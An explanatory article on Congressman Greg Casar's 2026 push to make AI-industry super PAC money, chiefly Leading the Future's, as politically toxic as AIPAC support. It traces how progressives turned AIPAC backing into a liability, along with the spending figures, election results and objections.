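# Greg Casar's campaign to make AI super PAC money "as toxic as AIPAC"

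## Casar's demand and the groups it concerned

In 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, urged his party to refuse campaign support from the artificial intelligence industry, especially from Leading the Future (LTF), a political fund that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus (CPC), the group of progressive Democrats in Congress. He wanted Democrats to treat AI money as many of them had come to treat support from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group whose backing had become a liability in the party's primaries. He wanted AI money to become "toxic" in the same way, so that a candidate who accepted it would lose more votes and standing than the money could gain.

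Casar made the comparison on 6 August 2026 in an interview with the news channel MS NOW. He predicted that Democrats would before long find money from LTF, and from other large donors who oppose AI rules, "as toxic as AIPAC is today". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported the interview and his argument for giving up the money. Casar said that more than three quarters of Americans want sensible AI rules, and that a party that clearly stood with them should win their votes, "even if it means we don't win over all the money". The same day, he introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and pay for public jobs.

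Casar issued the second statement on 30 September, just after The New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had no plans to give LTF more than the $25 million he and his wife had already given. *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Casar as writing that "the pressure is working". He said that progressives had "worked hard to make LTF as toxic as AIPAC", that one of LTF's biggest donors was now backing out, and that Democrats should "reject AI billionaires' money".

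Casar's campaign was at least five months old by 1 October, although that day's coverage makes his demand look like a reaction to the Brockman news. In March The Nation (2026) had compared corporate lobbies to hydras that grow two heads for each one lost, with AIPAC as the current monster and an AI-funded advertisement as the illustration. In mid-April advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats asking them to reject LTF's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, says Brockman sent the message to his staff in June. If that is right, Casar's August interview cannot have prompted it.

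In August, Casar named LTF and donors who oppose regulation. Read literally, the September phrase "AI billionaires' money" also covers rich donors who want more regulation, some of whom are in the AI industry. The advertisement in The Nation's illustration supported Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who five months later joined Casar in introducing his AI bill.

### What Casar could ask of his caucus

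Casar worked as a labour organiser before he entered the House in January 2023. His district runs from East Austin to the west side of San Antonio, according to his office. In January 2025 he became chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the youngest leader it has had. NOTUS's *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message* described how the "affordability agenda" he promoted in his first months as chair already targeted super PACs. The caucus's legislative priorities include a law to limit contributions to super PACs. His opposition to AI donors was therefore consistent with his existing position on campaign money.

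The caucus has more than 100 members and has had some means of disciplining them since a 2020 reform. Members must vote together on positions that two thirds of the caucus supports, and anyone who does so less than 66% of the time risks expulsion, according to In These Times' *For the First Time, the Progressive Caucus Will Have Real Power*. They must also attend a share of the meetings, co-sponsor a certain number of caucus-supported bills and pay higher dues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Spending Bill Tests House Progressive Strength, New Rules*.

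The caucus took an official position on AI in November 2025, when Republicans were considering using the annual defence bill to block state AI laws. After a survey of members, a supermajority voted to oppose the measure. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) argued that state laws were then the only protection American consumers had.

These duties all concern work inside Congress, not fundraising, so a member could apparently ignore Casar's appeal and stay in good standing. The caucus's leaders had not held AIPAC's support against their own colleagues either. In 2026 they backed Adriano Espaillat, a New York incumbent supported by AIPAC, against a challenger who had made that support a central theme of her campaign. Jewish Currents' *Despite Anti-AIPAC Rhetoric, Congressional Progressives Rally Behind AIPAC-Backed Incumbent* reported that the leaders left members no opening to support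 her. Casar had a platform from which to address a large membership, but he could not order anyone to turn money down.

### Contributions, super PACs and dark money

American law distinguishes money given to a candidate from money that others spend on the candidate's race. A **direct contribution** goes to the candidate's own campaign. The law limits its size, and the candidate can refuse or return it.

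A **super PAC** is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its spending on advertisements, leaflets or text messages for or against a candidate is called an **independent expenditure**. Because the candidate a super PAC supports receives no money from it, they have nothing to return and can only disown the help in public.

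**Dark money** is election-related spending whose original donors are hidden from the public. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but they often receive money from organisations that don't have to, as Common Dreams noted when reporting figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending. Many of these organisations are 501(c)(4) groups, a class of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code.

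Companies and very rich individuals have been a growing source of such spending since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which wants the law changed, counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. That total includes donors who were paying to defeat each other's candidates.

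### Leading the Future

LTF launched in August 2025 as a political operation for the whole AI industry, with more than $100 million already committed. Its first backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The launch statement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto as leaders. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consultancy that has worked for much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and then chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

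The statement also said that super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, for candidates who shared the agenda and against those who did not. It said 501(c)(4) nonprofits would draft policy, score legislators on their records and run publicity campaigns. In practice, LTF raises money centrally and passes it to Think Big, a super PAC that works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Its nonprofit arm is Build American AI. LTF also gave money to a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida.

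Figures for LTF's funds vary widely. LTF said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its campaign finance filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show much less. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found receipts of $50.8 million for the super PAC, including $12.5 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $49.6 million in cash across the network at the start of the year. AI Money Watch, a tracker run by critics of the industry, put the cash at $70 million. The larger figures may include pledges and money for the nonprofit, which the FEC filings would not show. The Brockmans account for one large gap because they pledged $50 million and paid half.

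LTF had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and about a third of that was the Brockmans' $25 million. At the end of the month it still held $31.5 million after sending $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Spending was slow after that. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) put the network's spending to date at $28.4 million, just over a quarter of the sum LTF had advertised at its launch.

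LTF says it wants a single set of federal rules. Vlasto said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the candidates it supports would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" that creates jobs, beats China and protects users. In SiliconANGLE (2025), its leaders warned against a "patchwork of regulation", with each state writing its own law. They have denied that the goal is deregulation and spoken of "sensible guardrails", according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*.

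Casar's description of the donors as billionaires "lobbying for no regulation" therefore goes further than anything LTF says about itself. But a national framework can be strict or nearly empty, and its effect also depends on timing. If Congress cancels state AI laws before writing its own, companies face few rules in the meantime, and in 2026 Congress had made almost no progress on writing any. Hashim and Irwin list among LTF's positions the preemption of state laws (a federal override) without an equivalent federal standard. On that reading, LTF's aim is in practice fairly close to Casar's caricature of it.

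### The method LTF took from Fairshake

LTF copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake built up a very large reserve, then spent it on allies and possible allies in both parties and against candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked. Each race also served as a warning to politicians with no strong view on cryptocurrency, who could see what had happened to colleagues who opposed the industry and to those who supported it. Because Fairshake had money left over, it could get politicians' attention even in districts where it had not spent any.

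According to the article on Lieu's website, Fairshake spent $200 million in 2024, while Sledge mentions only tens of millions. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) and made progress on a wider bill that the large crypto companies wanted. AI investors, some of whom had funded Fairshake, had good reason to find this encouraging, although the sequence does not prove that the money caused the legislation.

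Ron Conway, a Democratic donor who gave Fairshake $500,000, had also fallen out with it. He was due to meet Schumer about crypto legislation in 2024. Just before the meeting, Fairshake bought $12 million of advertisements for the Republican running against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Conway broke with the group in a furious email, which Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025) recounts. A year later he was funding LTF alongside the same people. By October 2026 he regretted that too, according to his colleague Jay Carney. A fund that helps both parties will sooner or later spend against the party of some of its donors. Casar's campaign could use that conflict because several of LTF's backers cared what Democrats thought of them.

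LTF followed the pattern closely in its first year. It spent more than $1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and over $960,000 supporting James Kingston, a Georgia Republican. Its chief target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. LTF's network spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. Before the vote, Molly White, an independent researcher who studies the industry's political spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs' message was mainly for other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat".

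### Public First and AIPAC

An AI super PAC, meaning one funded mainly by AI companies, their executives or their investors, can stand on either side of the argument about regulation. Public First, a network that supports tighter regulation, appeared a few months after LTF to counter it. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), its core is a nonprofit, Public First Action, tied to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, and its priorities include transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips and opposition to any override of state laws without a strong federal standard. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) attached the condition that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", but this covers only Anthropic's own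 gifts. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of that by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network. The PACs affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by late June, against $23.5 million for LTF's.

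AIPAC lobbies Congress for close American support of Israel. Its super PAC, the United Democracy Project (UDP), makes independent expenditures in both parties' primaries. UDP had spent $11.6 million by late May 2026, some of it against Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Tom Malinowski, a Democrat, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Think Big had spent $8.2 million by the same date. A group of senators said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that AIPAC-affiliated groups had more than $90 million. AI and AIPAC-aligned groups backed the same candidate in at least one race. Elect Chicago Women, an AIPAC-aligned group, spent $9.8 million on two House candidates in Illinois. LTF also provided more than $1 million of support for one of them, former congresswoman Melissa Bean, who beat a progressive in the primary.

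## How progressives turned AIPAC's support into a liability

For most of its history, AIPAC lobbied Congress but did not back candidates. Ken Toltz, who began his political career there, recalled in Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026) that one of its basic rules was not to endorse anyone. AIPAC dropped that rule before the 2022 elections and set up UDP and a traditional political action committee (PAC), which can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Howard Kohr, AIPAC's chief executive at the time, said it wanted to defend its friends and "to send a message to detractors". The spending could send that message only if politicians knew AIPAC was behind it, so AIPAC at first had good reason to publicize its role in races.

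### The primaries of 2022 and 2024

UDP spent $26 million in its first two-year election cycle. Almost all of it went into Democratic primaries, and Sludge (2024) reported that no other super PAC spent as much on them. The primary effectively decides who represents a safely Democratic district in Congress, and House primaries are cheap enough that a few million dollars stands out.

One of UDP's first targets was Summer Lee, a state legislator running for Congress in western Pennsylvania. An organiser from the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, who phoned voters for Lee described the race in *AIPAC's Dangerous New Antidemocratic Project*, published in The Nation in May 2022. An early poll had Lee ahead of her main opponent by double digits. UDP then spent millions of dollars on ads that called her a false Democrat who wanted to destroy the party. Lee won, but her supporters thought she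 would have won by a landslide without UDP's spending. She won her primary again in 2024. In North Carolina, AIPAC spent $5 million against two other progressives, Nida Allam and Erica Smith, and both lost.

UDP's best-known victories came in the 2024 cycle, when it spent $37.9 million, more than half of it on two races. It spent more than $13 million in one New York district, according to *AIPAC faces test of its power in Illinois primary* (Askarinam, Sweedler and Brown, 2026). There the challenger George Latimer defeated Jamaal Bowman, a sitting congressman and a vocal critic of Israel. UDP spent another $8.5 million against Cori Bush of Missouri, who lost to Wesley Bell. Justice Democrats, a group that funds left-wing candidates in primaries, spent about $1.5 million supporting Bush, according to ABC News' *A pro-Israel super PAC helped defeat one Squad member*.

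AIPAC's total election spending in 2024, including UDP's, passed $100 million, which The Intercept (2025) described as the most by any single-issue group. AIPAC publicly celebrated the results. At the end of 2024, the obvious lesson for progressives in Congress was that they could lose their seats for criticising Israel.

### Naming the spender

The campaign against AIPAC started from the oddity that its advertisements almost never mentioned Israel. UDP attacked Lee over her loyalty to the Democratic Party. In early 2026 it attacked Tom Malinowski, a former New Jersey congressman, over his votes on immigration enforcement. The Sunrise organiser argued in 2022 that AIPAC left Israel out because it knew people did not base their votes on it.

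Progressives therefore began telling voters who had paid for campaign ads. In the clearest case, four candidates for different Illinois seats held a joint press conference in February 2026 to identify AIPAC as the organization behind newly formed groups that were advertising in their races. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar accused AIPAC the next day of "using shell organizations to try to crush progressive candidates in secret". Six months later, he predicted the same disgrace for LTF.

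Once voters know who paid for an advertisement, the candidate it attacks can use it too. Abdul El-Sayed did this in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, which he won in August. Two weeks before the vote, *Ask her about why AIPAC spent $30 million on her Michigan Senate campaign* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that UDP had spent about $30 million to help his opponent, Representative Haley Stevens, in advertisements that never mentioned Israel. El-Sayed attacked Stevens for having AIPAC's support, so each new advertisement gave him another example.

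AIPAC's later efforts to hide its own name are much better evidence that it knew it was unpopular than the lack of references to Israel in UDP's advertisements. The advertisements mentioned Israel just as little in 2022, when its name did its candidates little harm, and UDP may have avoided the subject simply because most voters care more about other things.

### Republican donors and public lists

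Campaigners also argued to Democrats with no strong view on Israel that Republican money was choosing their nominees. Progressive groups called UDP a super PAC funded by Republican donors. AIPAC had also endorsed 109 Republican members of Congress who voted to overturn the result of the 2020 presidential election. The Sunrise organiser publicised that number in 2022, and Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota congresswoman, repeated it in a March 2024 post that Truthout reproduced.

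When the organiser wrote to a rabbi on AIPAC's National Council about the endorsements, the rabbi replied that AIPAC was a "single-issue organization" concerned only with keeping both parties behind the alliance with Israel. That position was consistent, but it did little to satisfy Democrats who thought the 2020 vote was more serious. Ron Kampeas, a former Washington bureau chief of the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, told NPR that the endorsements had contributed to AIPAC's friction with Democrats. He also blamed AIPAC's campaign against Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, which predated the super PAC by several years.

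Lists of recipients tied criticism of AIPAC to individual members of Congress. Activist projects such as Track AIPAC use public filings to publish totals for individual members. The Intercept compiled its own record of AIPAC's spending in 2024 and another in October 2026. Challengers could look up an incumbent's total and put it on a leaflet.

A lifetime total can mislead because it mixes old contributions with recent ones and doesn't show how the member votes now. Some lists also combine contributions the candidate accepted with independent expenditures the candidate could not have stopped. These figures still had an effect, and many candidates gave up AIPAC contributions "rather than give their challengers a new line of attack", according to The Jewish Press' *AIPAC Says it Will Stop Endorsing, Making Direct Political Donations* (2026).

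### The Reject AIPAC coalition

On 11 March 2024 more than 20 progressive organisations launched a coalition called Reject AIPAC. Its members included Justice Democrats, the Working Families Party, the Sunrise Movement, the Democratic Socialists of America and Our Revolution. Several were Jewish groups, including Jewish Voice for Peace Action and IfNotNow. Mondoweiss (2024), a news site critical of Israel, listed 22 members and three lines of work: defending incumbents in elections, lobbying on Capitol Hill, and persuading members of Congress to sign a pledge.

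The pledge asked members to affirm their support for Palestinian rights and to reject AIPAC, according to The 19th (2024). The coalition more broadly asked candidates for federal office to refuse AIPAC's endorsements and contributions. A candidate can keep both promises by turning down AIPAC's support, but UDP can still spend in the race.

The coalition's immediate purpose was defensive. In NewsNation's *More than 20 progressive groups form a coalition to counter pro-Israel groups*, Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats said that party leaders usually object when someone challenges a sitting member, but had shown less energy for the "handful of Black and brown progressive incumbents" whom AIPAC threatened. The groups promised a seven-figure campaign, according to *Progressives launch 'Reject AIPAC' effort as Democratic divides over Israel deepen* (Siegel, 2024). AIPAC was reportedly preparing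 to spend $100 million.

Judged by that purpose, the first year went badly. Bowman lost in June and Bush in August, when the coalition was in full operation and the war in Gaza was months old. In Oregon, the progressive Susheela Jayapal also lost, to Maxine Dexter, a physician who had late help that turned out to come from AIPAC. The pledge did not protect the people it was meant for in 2024, but it gave later candidates wording to use and a list of organisations that would support them for using it.

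### Democrats who stopped taking the money

The refusals came later, some from members AIPAC had helped elect. In August 2025, House Democrats Morgan McGarvey of Kentucky and Deborah Ross and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina said they would no longer accept its contributions. AIPAC's support for McGarvey and Ross in 2024 totaled $104,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gaza conflict drives some AIPAC-backed Democrats to reject 2026 cash*.

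Foushee had far more to explain, because UDP spent some $2 million to help her beat Allam in 2022. Spending by AIPAC and its allies totaled more than $3 million, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Her views on the war had begun to change well before she renounced the money. In 2024 she boycotted Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech to Congress and signed a letter urging President Biden to ensure that military aid did not worsen the crisis in Gaza.

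Cory Booker, a New Jersey senator with a long history of courting AIPAC, was still receiving donations it gathered at the end of 2025. He stopped accepting them in 2026, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, and said that nobody should take PAC money from anyone. That promise is broader than the coalition's but also softer, because it lets a politician stop taking AIPAC's money without criticising the group. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, pledged early in his race not to take AIPAC's money.

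In other cases, AIPAC appears to have ended the relationship. In July 2026, more than 100 House Democrats voted to end American aid to Israel. AIPAC then appeared to remove them from the web page its supporters used to donate, according to a New York Times report quoted by Political Wire (2026). It had endorsed 15 of them for re-election. Counting every Democrat who no longer receives AIPAC money would therefore overstate what the pledge achieved, because the count would include these members as well as those who chose to refuse the money.

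AIPAC's early help did not guarantee that Dexter would side with it in Congress. AIPAC endorsed her in 2024, and UDP spent more than $2 million to support her. Once in office, she co-sponsored a bill to restrict weapons sales to Israel and a measure accusing the country of genocide, The Forward reported.

Progressives' last step was to recruit and support candidates who made AIPAC an issue. In February 2026, Justice Democrats and a new pro-Palestinian group, the Peace, Accountability, and Leadership PAC, endorsed the activist Kat Abughazaleh in Illinois, The Intercept (2026) reported. A special primary in New Jersey that month had already somewhat encouraged such candidates. UDP spent $2.3 million there against Malinowski, who described himself as pro-Israel but opposed unconditional aid. He narrowly lost to Analilia Mejia, a progressive organiser who was far more critical of Israel. AIPAC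 said her victory had been "an anticipated possibility". Malinowski, who had once run with AIPAC's support, said he would not back any candidate it supported that year.

### New names in Illinois

AIPAC had tried to avoid this problem in Dexter's Oregon primary. The American Prospect (2026) reported that money reached her late in the race through super PACs that AIPAC had funded. The main one, 314 Action, denied having any AIPAC money, and records disproving this came out only after she had won.

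AIPAC used a larger version of the method in Illinois, where Democrats held primaries on 17 March 2026. Two groups, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, appeared in late January, so late that they did not have to disclose their donors until after the vote. Reporters had to rely on indirect evidence, such as suppliers the groups shared with UDP, and AIPAC declined to say whether it was connected to them. On the Friday after the primaries, filings showed that UDP had supplied $5.3 million of the $14.1 million the two groups had raised, according to the NBC News report *AIPAC super PAC funded big-spending Illinois groups*.

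Their advertisements called for more women in office and a lower cost of living. A third group, Chicago Progressive Partnership, attacked left-wing candidates for not being left-wing enough. Axios' *AIPAC's plan to sink progressives* described one advertisement that used an old investment in Tesla to tie the progressive Junaid Ahmed to Elon Musk. Another brought up the Republican opinions Abughazaleh had held as a teenager.

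The table gives the main sums, most of them from IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. The figure for advertisements against Ahmed comes from Axios.

| House district | AIPAC-linked spending | Favoured candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Affordable Chicago Now, nearly $4.4 million | Donna Miller | Won |
| 7th | UDP, $5 million | Melissa Conyears-Ervin | Lost to La Shawn Ford |
| 8th | Elect Chicago Women, $3.9 million; Chicago Progressive Partnership, nearly $600,000 against Ahmed | Melissa Bean | Won |
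| 9th | Elect Chicago Women, $5.8 million; Elect Democratic Women Action Fund, more than $500,000; Chicago Progressive Partnership, sum disputed | Laura Fine | Third; Daniel Biss won |

In all, the groups spent more than $20 million and won two of the four races. In the 2nd district, Miller also beat a candidate backed by AI money.

They spent the most in the 9th district, where their aims were also hardest to follow. They first attacked Biss, the mayor of Evanston, who is Jewish and supports conditions on aid to Israel, then switched to attacking Abughazaleh when she rose in the polls. WTTW News' *AIPAC Claims Credit for Miller, Bean Victories and Abughazaleh, Amiwala Defeats* (2026) reported that Chicago Progressive Partnership also spent $1.2 million promoting Bushra Amiwala, another critic of Israel. Amiwala called the spending a transparent attempt to split the progressive vote.

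The tactic may have made a difference, but only if at least three quarters of Amiwala's voters would otherwise have chosen Abughazaleh. Biss finished with just under 30%, Abughazaleh with just under 26% and Amiwala with a little over 5%, according to The Intercept's *Illinois Results* (2026). If the tactic worked, it elected Biss, whom Elect Chicago Women had spent nearly $1.5 million opposing.

Even the amount spent against Abughazaleh is uncertain. IPM Newsroom put Chicago Progressive Partnership's share at $266,000, and The Intercept put it at about $1.2 million. *Layered PAC Money Trace*, from Hidden Influence Tracker, an anonymous project that uses federal filings, put it at $3.28 million. The dates each count covers and the way the group assigns its spending to candidates may explain part of the difference. Voters had even less information before the election.

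Both sides declared victory. AIPAC called it "a terrible night for anti-Israel candidates" and stressed the defeats of Abughazaleh and Amiwala. Biss told his supporters that the 9th district was not for sale. Jeremy Ben-Ami, president of the liberal pro-Israel group J Street, which had raised money for Biss, said candidates no longer needed to fear AIPAC's spending.

The March 2026 results show that candidates could still win with AIPAC's support. Biss and Ford condemned AIPAC and won, but Ahmed and another progressive, Robert Peters, condemned it just as loudly and lost to the candidates it supported. Miller won even though Jan Schakowsky, the retiring congresswoman from the 9th district, had withdrawn her endorsement over the pro-Israel support Miller was receiving. However, AIPAC spent most of its money through groups whose names voters would not recognise, which is hard to explain unless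 it thought its own name would lose votes.

### The October 2026 decision

On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, AIPAC announced that it would stop endorsing candidates and giving them money from its PAC. UDP would continue to operate, according to *AIPAC halts endorsements and direct contributions to candidates* (Miller, 2026).

A third change, which drew less attention, was to how AIPAC's supporters give to candidates. Previously, they could choose a candidate from a list on AIPAC's website and donate through AIPAC, and the candidate's campaign had to record that the money had come that way. Now AIPAC organises its members to give directly, so campaigns no longer record its role. Its PAC will give to other political organisations instead of to candidates. A candidate can now truthfully say that they take nothing from AIPAC while receiving large sums from members whom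 AIPAC has encouraged to give, and public lists of recipients will be harder to compile.

AIPAC's spokeswoman, Daryn Sousa, said that its mission and strategy had not changed and that members had given more than $90 million directly to candidates in the cycle. In a letter to members, its leaders said they wanted a "more strategic, consequential and nimble political operation". AIPAC also pointed out that many lawmakers now refuse PAC money from every interest group, which would make its own PAC less useful whatever they thought of Israel. Booker's promise is an example. But in the same letter, AIPAC's leaders called the political environment one of the most challenging in recent memory and predicted that the difficulties would grow.

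Others read AIPAC's decision to end direct donations to candidates as a response to its damaged reputation. Edelson (2026), in *AIPAC changes political strategy after election losses, ends direct donations to candidates*, wrote that AIPAC meant to counter the backlash over the political harm of being associated with it. Lara Friedman, president of the Foundation for Middle East Peace, said AIPAC's brand had become "politically radioactive".

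Friedman said so in a report that otherwise warned progressives against celebrating. *AIPAC Isn't Retreating. Here's How It's Already Shaping the Next Congress* (Lacy, 2026) found that AIPAC or UDP had spent money on 333 of the 473 seats up for election, and that their candidates still won far more often than they lost. Lacy thought AIPAC was weakened but still dominant, and was becoming more secretive. Her colleague Maia Hibbett made the same point in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

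The general election a week later appeared to show the opposite. AIPAC's committees had spent $84.1 million on races decided by the following day, and $55.3 million of that went to races its side lost, according to Responsible Statecraft's *AIPAC dumped more than $55 million into losing midterm races* (2026). The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of AIPAC. By its count, the share of UDP's money that went to races that ended as AIPAC wished was 69% in 2022, 87% in 2024 and 34% in 2026.

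The two findings are compatible because Lacy's measure counts races and Responsible Statecraft's counts dollars. If AIPAC gives $5,000 to a safe incumbent, that adds a win to Lacy's count but barely changes Responsible Statecraft's figure. Michigan, where UDP spent $31.5 million, has almost no effect on Lacy's measure but dominates Responsible Statecraft's. Excluding Michigan, about 55% of AIPAC's money went to races it won, which is still clearly worse than in 2022. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 2026 figure includes several smaller PACs, while the earlier figures cover only UDP.

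AIPAC therefore kept most of its supporters in Congress but lost much of its power to decide contested Democratic primaries. Candidates it backed still won some of them. UDP spent $5.7 million to help Adrian Boafo win a Democratic nomination in Maryland, and in New Hampshire two Democrats AIPAC had raised money for, Chris Pappas and Maggie Goodlander, beat opponents who accused Israel of genocide. UDP also helped defeat Thomas Massie in his Republican primary.

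Even Republicans had begun to distance themselves from AIPAC. In August Axios reported that talks between AIPAC and Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, had stalled, although UDP had nearly $60 million in the bank at the end of July. Al-Monitor's *US midterms put pro-Israel powerhouse AIPAC on defensive* (2026) reports that Rogers's allies at one point asked the group to stop spending on him. El-Sayed won in November and thanked AIPAC for the chance to beat it twice, but UDP had already spent some $30 million of its Michigan total by mid-August, so he faced its heaviest spending in only one of the two races.

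### Organising and the war

The polls suggest that this shift had a larger cause than the work of progressives, who have an interest in taking credit for it. In February 2026 Gallup found that 41% of Americans sympathised more with the Palestinians and 36% more with the Israelis, the first time in more than 20 years of asking that Israel had come second. An NBC poll in March found that only 32% viewed Israel positively. The Washington Examiner's *AIPAC and crypto money falls short in Illinois primary races* noted that Democrats and independents accounted for most of the decline. By the summer, a Pew survey found that 60% of adults had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Kampeas connected the change to the devastation in Gaza, and the war with Iran made it worse.

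These polls measure opinion of Israel. The poll most directly about AIPAC circulated in February 2026, when Common Dreams reported that nearly half of Democratic voters in competitive districts said they could "never" support a candidate they knew AIPAC was backing. But the respondents had just heard who the backer was, and they were judging an imaginary candidate with no other qualities. It is also easy to say "never" to a pollster. Miller and Bean won Democratic primaries a month later.

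*It's so over for AIPAC* (Yglesias, 2026) gives the fullest argument that a shift in public opinion made AIPAC's support a liability. Yglesias argues that AIPAC's real strength was public support for Israel, not its money. Most Americans regarded Israel as the good side in a long conflict, so candidates who complained about the Israel lobby got little sympathy, and a challenger could take AIPAC's money and campaign on other issues. Once voters stopped seeing Israel that way, complaints about the lobby became effective. AIPAC was left with only its money, and its opponents could raise money too.

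The campaign's record fits his account. Progressives were already naming AIPAC and publicising its Republican endorsements in 2022, when Allam and Smith lost. In 2024 they had a coalition, a pledge and a budget, but Bowman and Bush still lost. The same methods worked much better in 2026, after opinion had moved for two more years. The defeats of two incumbents are limited evidence, and the organisers had also gained experience and allies by 2026. Still, if organising had been the main cause, some of the benefit should have appeared in 2024.

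Republican behaviour supports the same conclusion. On the day of the midterms, President Trump said he wanted to end aid to Israel. Vice President JD Vance later said the relationship with Israel was one reason voters had left the party. Progressive groups had almost no influence on Republican politicians, so something else must have moved them, probably the wars.

A third cause, which Toltz stresses, is that AIPAC did some of the damage itself. He guesses that before 2022, fewer than one American in a thousand could have said what AIPAC was. Three cycles of heavy spending made it famous, and its choice of targets then turned former allies against it. Malinowski is the best example. Kampeas said Malinowski's openness to limits on military aid had become a centrist position, and AIPAC spent $2.3 million punishing him for it.

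Organisers connected an unpopular war to particular candidates. A voter in Chicago who was angry about Gaza had no way of knowing that a leaflet about the cost of living came from a pro-Israel group. Organisers had to find this out and keep publicising it until reporters asked every candidate about it. They also gave incumbents a standard way to show that they had changed, which was to renounce the money. None of this would have achieved much in 2018. The most important factor was a change in public opinion that the campaigners did not create, which is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat the campaign against another industry.

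The November result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in a wave that owed a great deal to rising prices and the Iran war. Yglesias points out that El-Sayed ran behind most of Michigan's Democratic House candidates, though he doubts that Israel was the main reason. The August primary is a much better test of whether AIPAC's support had become a liability, because Democrats were choosing between El-Sayed and a candidate with $30 million of AIPAC help.

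### The charge of singling AIPAC out

AIPAC and its defenders object that the campaign treats one lobby as uniquely corrupt. Patrick Dorton, UDP's spokesman, complained that left-wing candidates had singled out AIPAC and did not mention "any other organization". He described AIPAC as an American organisation made up of millions of voters whose cause is as legitimate as any other.

The spending figures partly support him. By August 2026 UDP had spent about $62 million in the cycle, while cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $72 million and AI groups more than $50 million. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets said national super PACs commonly set up affiliates with local-sounding names. Dany Bahar, an economist at Brown University, found AIPAC's win rate "pretty average", close to those of the National Rifle Association and Planned Parenthood.

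The more serious objection is that the attacks feed antisemitism. Van Jones, a Democratic political analyst, considers criticism of AIPAC and Israel fair, but he objects to calling an American organisation a front for a foreign government because that revives the old accusation that Jews are not loyal to their own country. Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Jewish Caucus, told the Associated Press that the people who talk most about AIPAC want to demonise Israel and break its relationship with the United States.

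Campaigners reply that they object to what AIPAC does. They complain most often about how much it spends, its Republican donors and the groups it hides behind, and they would make the same complaints about an oil company. The Reject AIPAC coalition presented its demand as a step towards "putting voters back at the center of our democracy". Jewish organisations helped to found the coalition, and Biss, one of AIPAC's most effective critics in 2026, is Jewish. The Sunrise organiser, whose family's rabbi held a position at AIPAC, argued that AIPAC's own conduct made antisemitic conspiracy theories harder to fight.

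The reply is convincing when critics object only to the money. Peters attacked cryptocurrency and AI groups along with AIPAC throughout his campaign, so Dorton's complaint does not apply to every critic. But the reply does not excuse remarks about foreign loyalty, which have come from outside the progressive campaign as well. When Massie conceded his Republican primary in May, he joked that he was delayed because it took a while to find his opponent in Tel Aviv.

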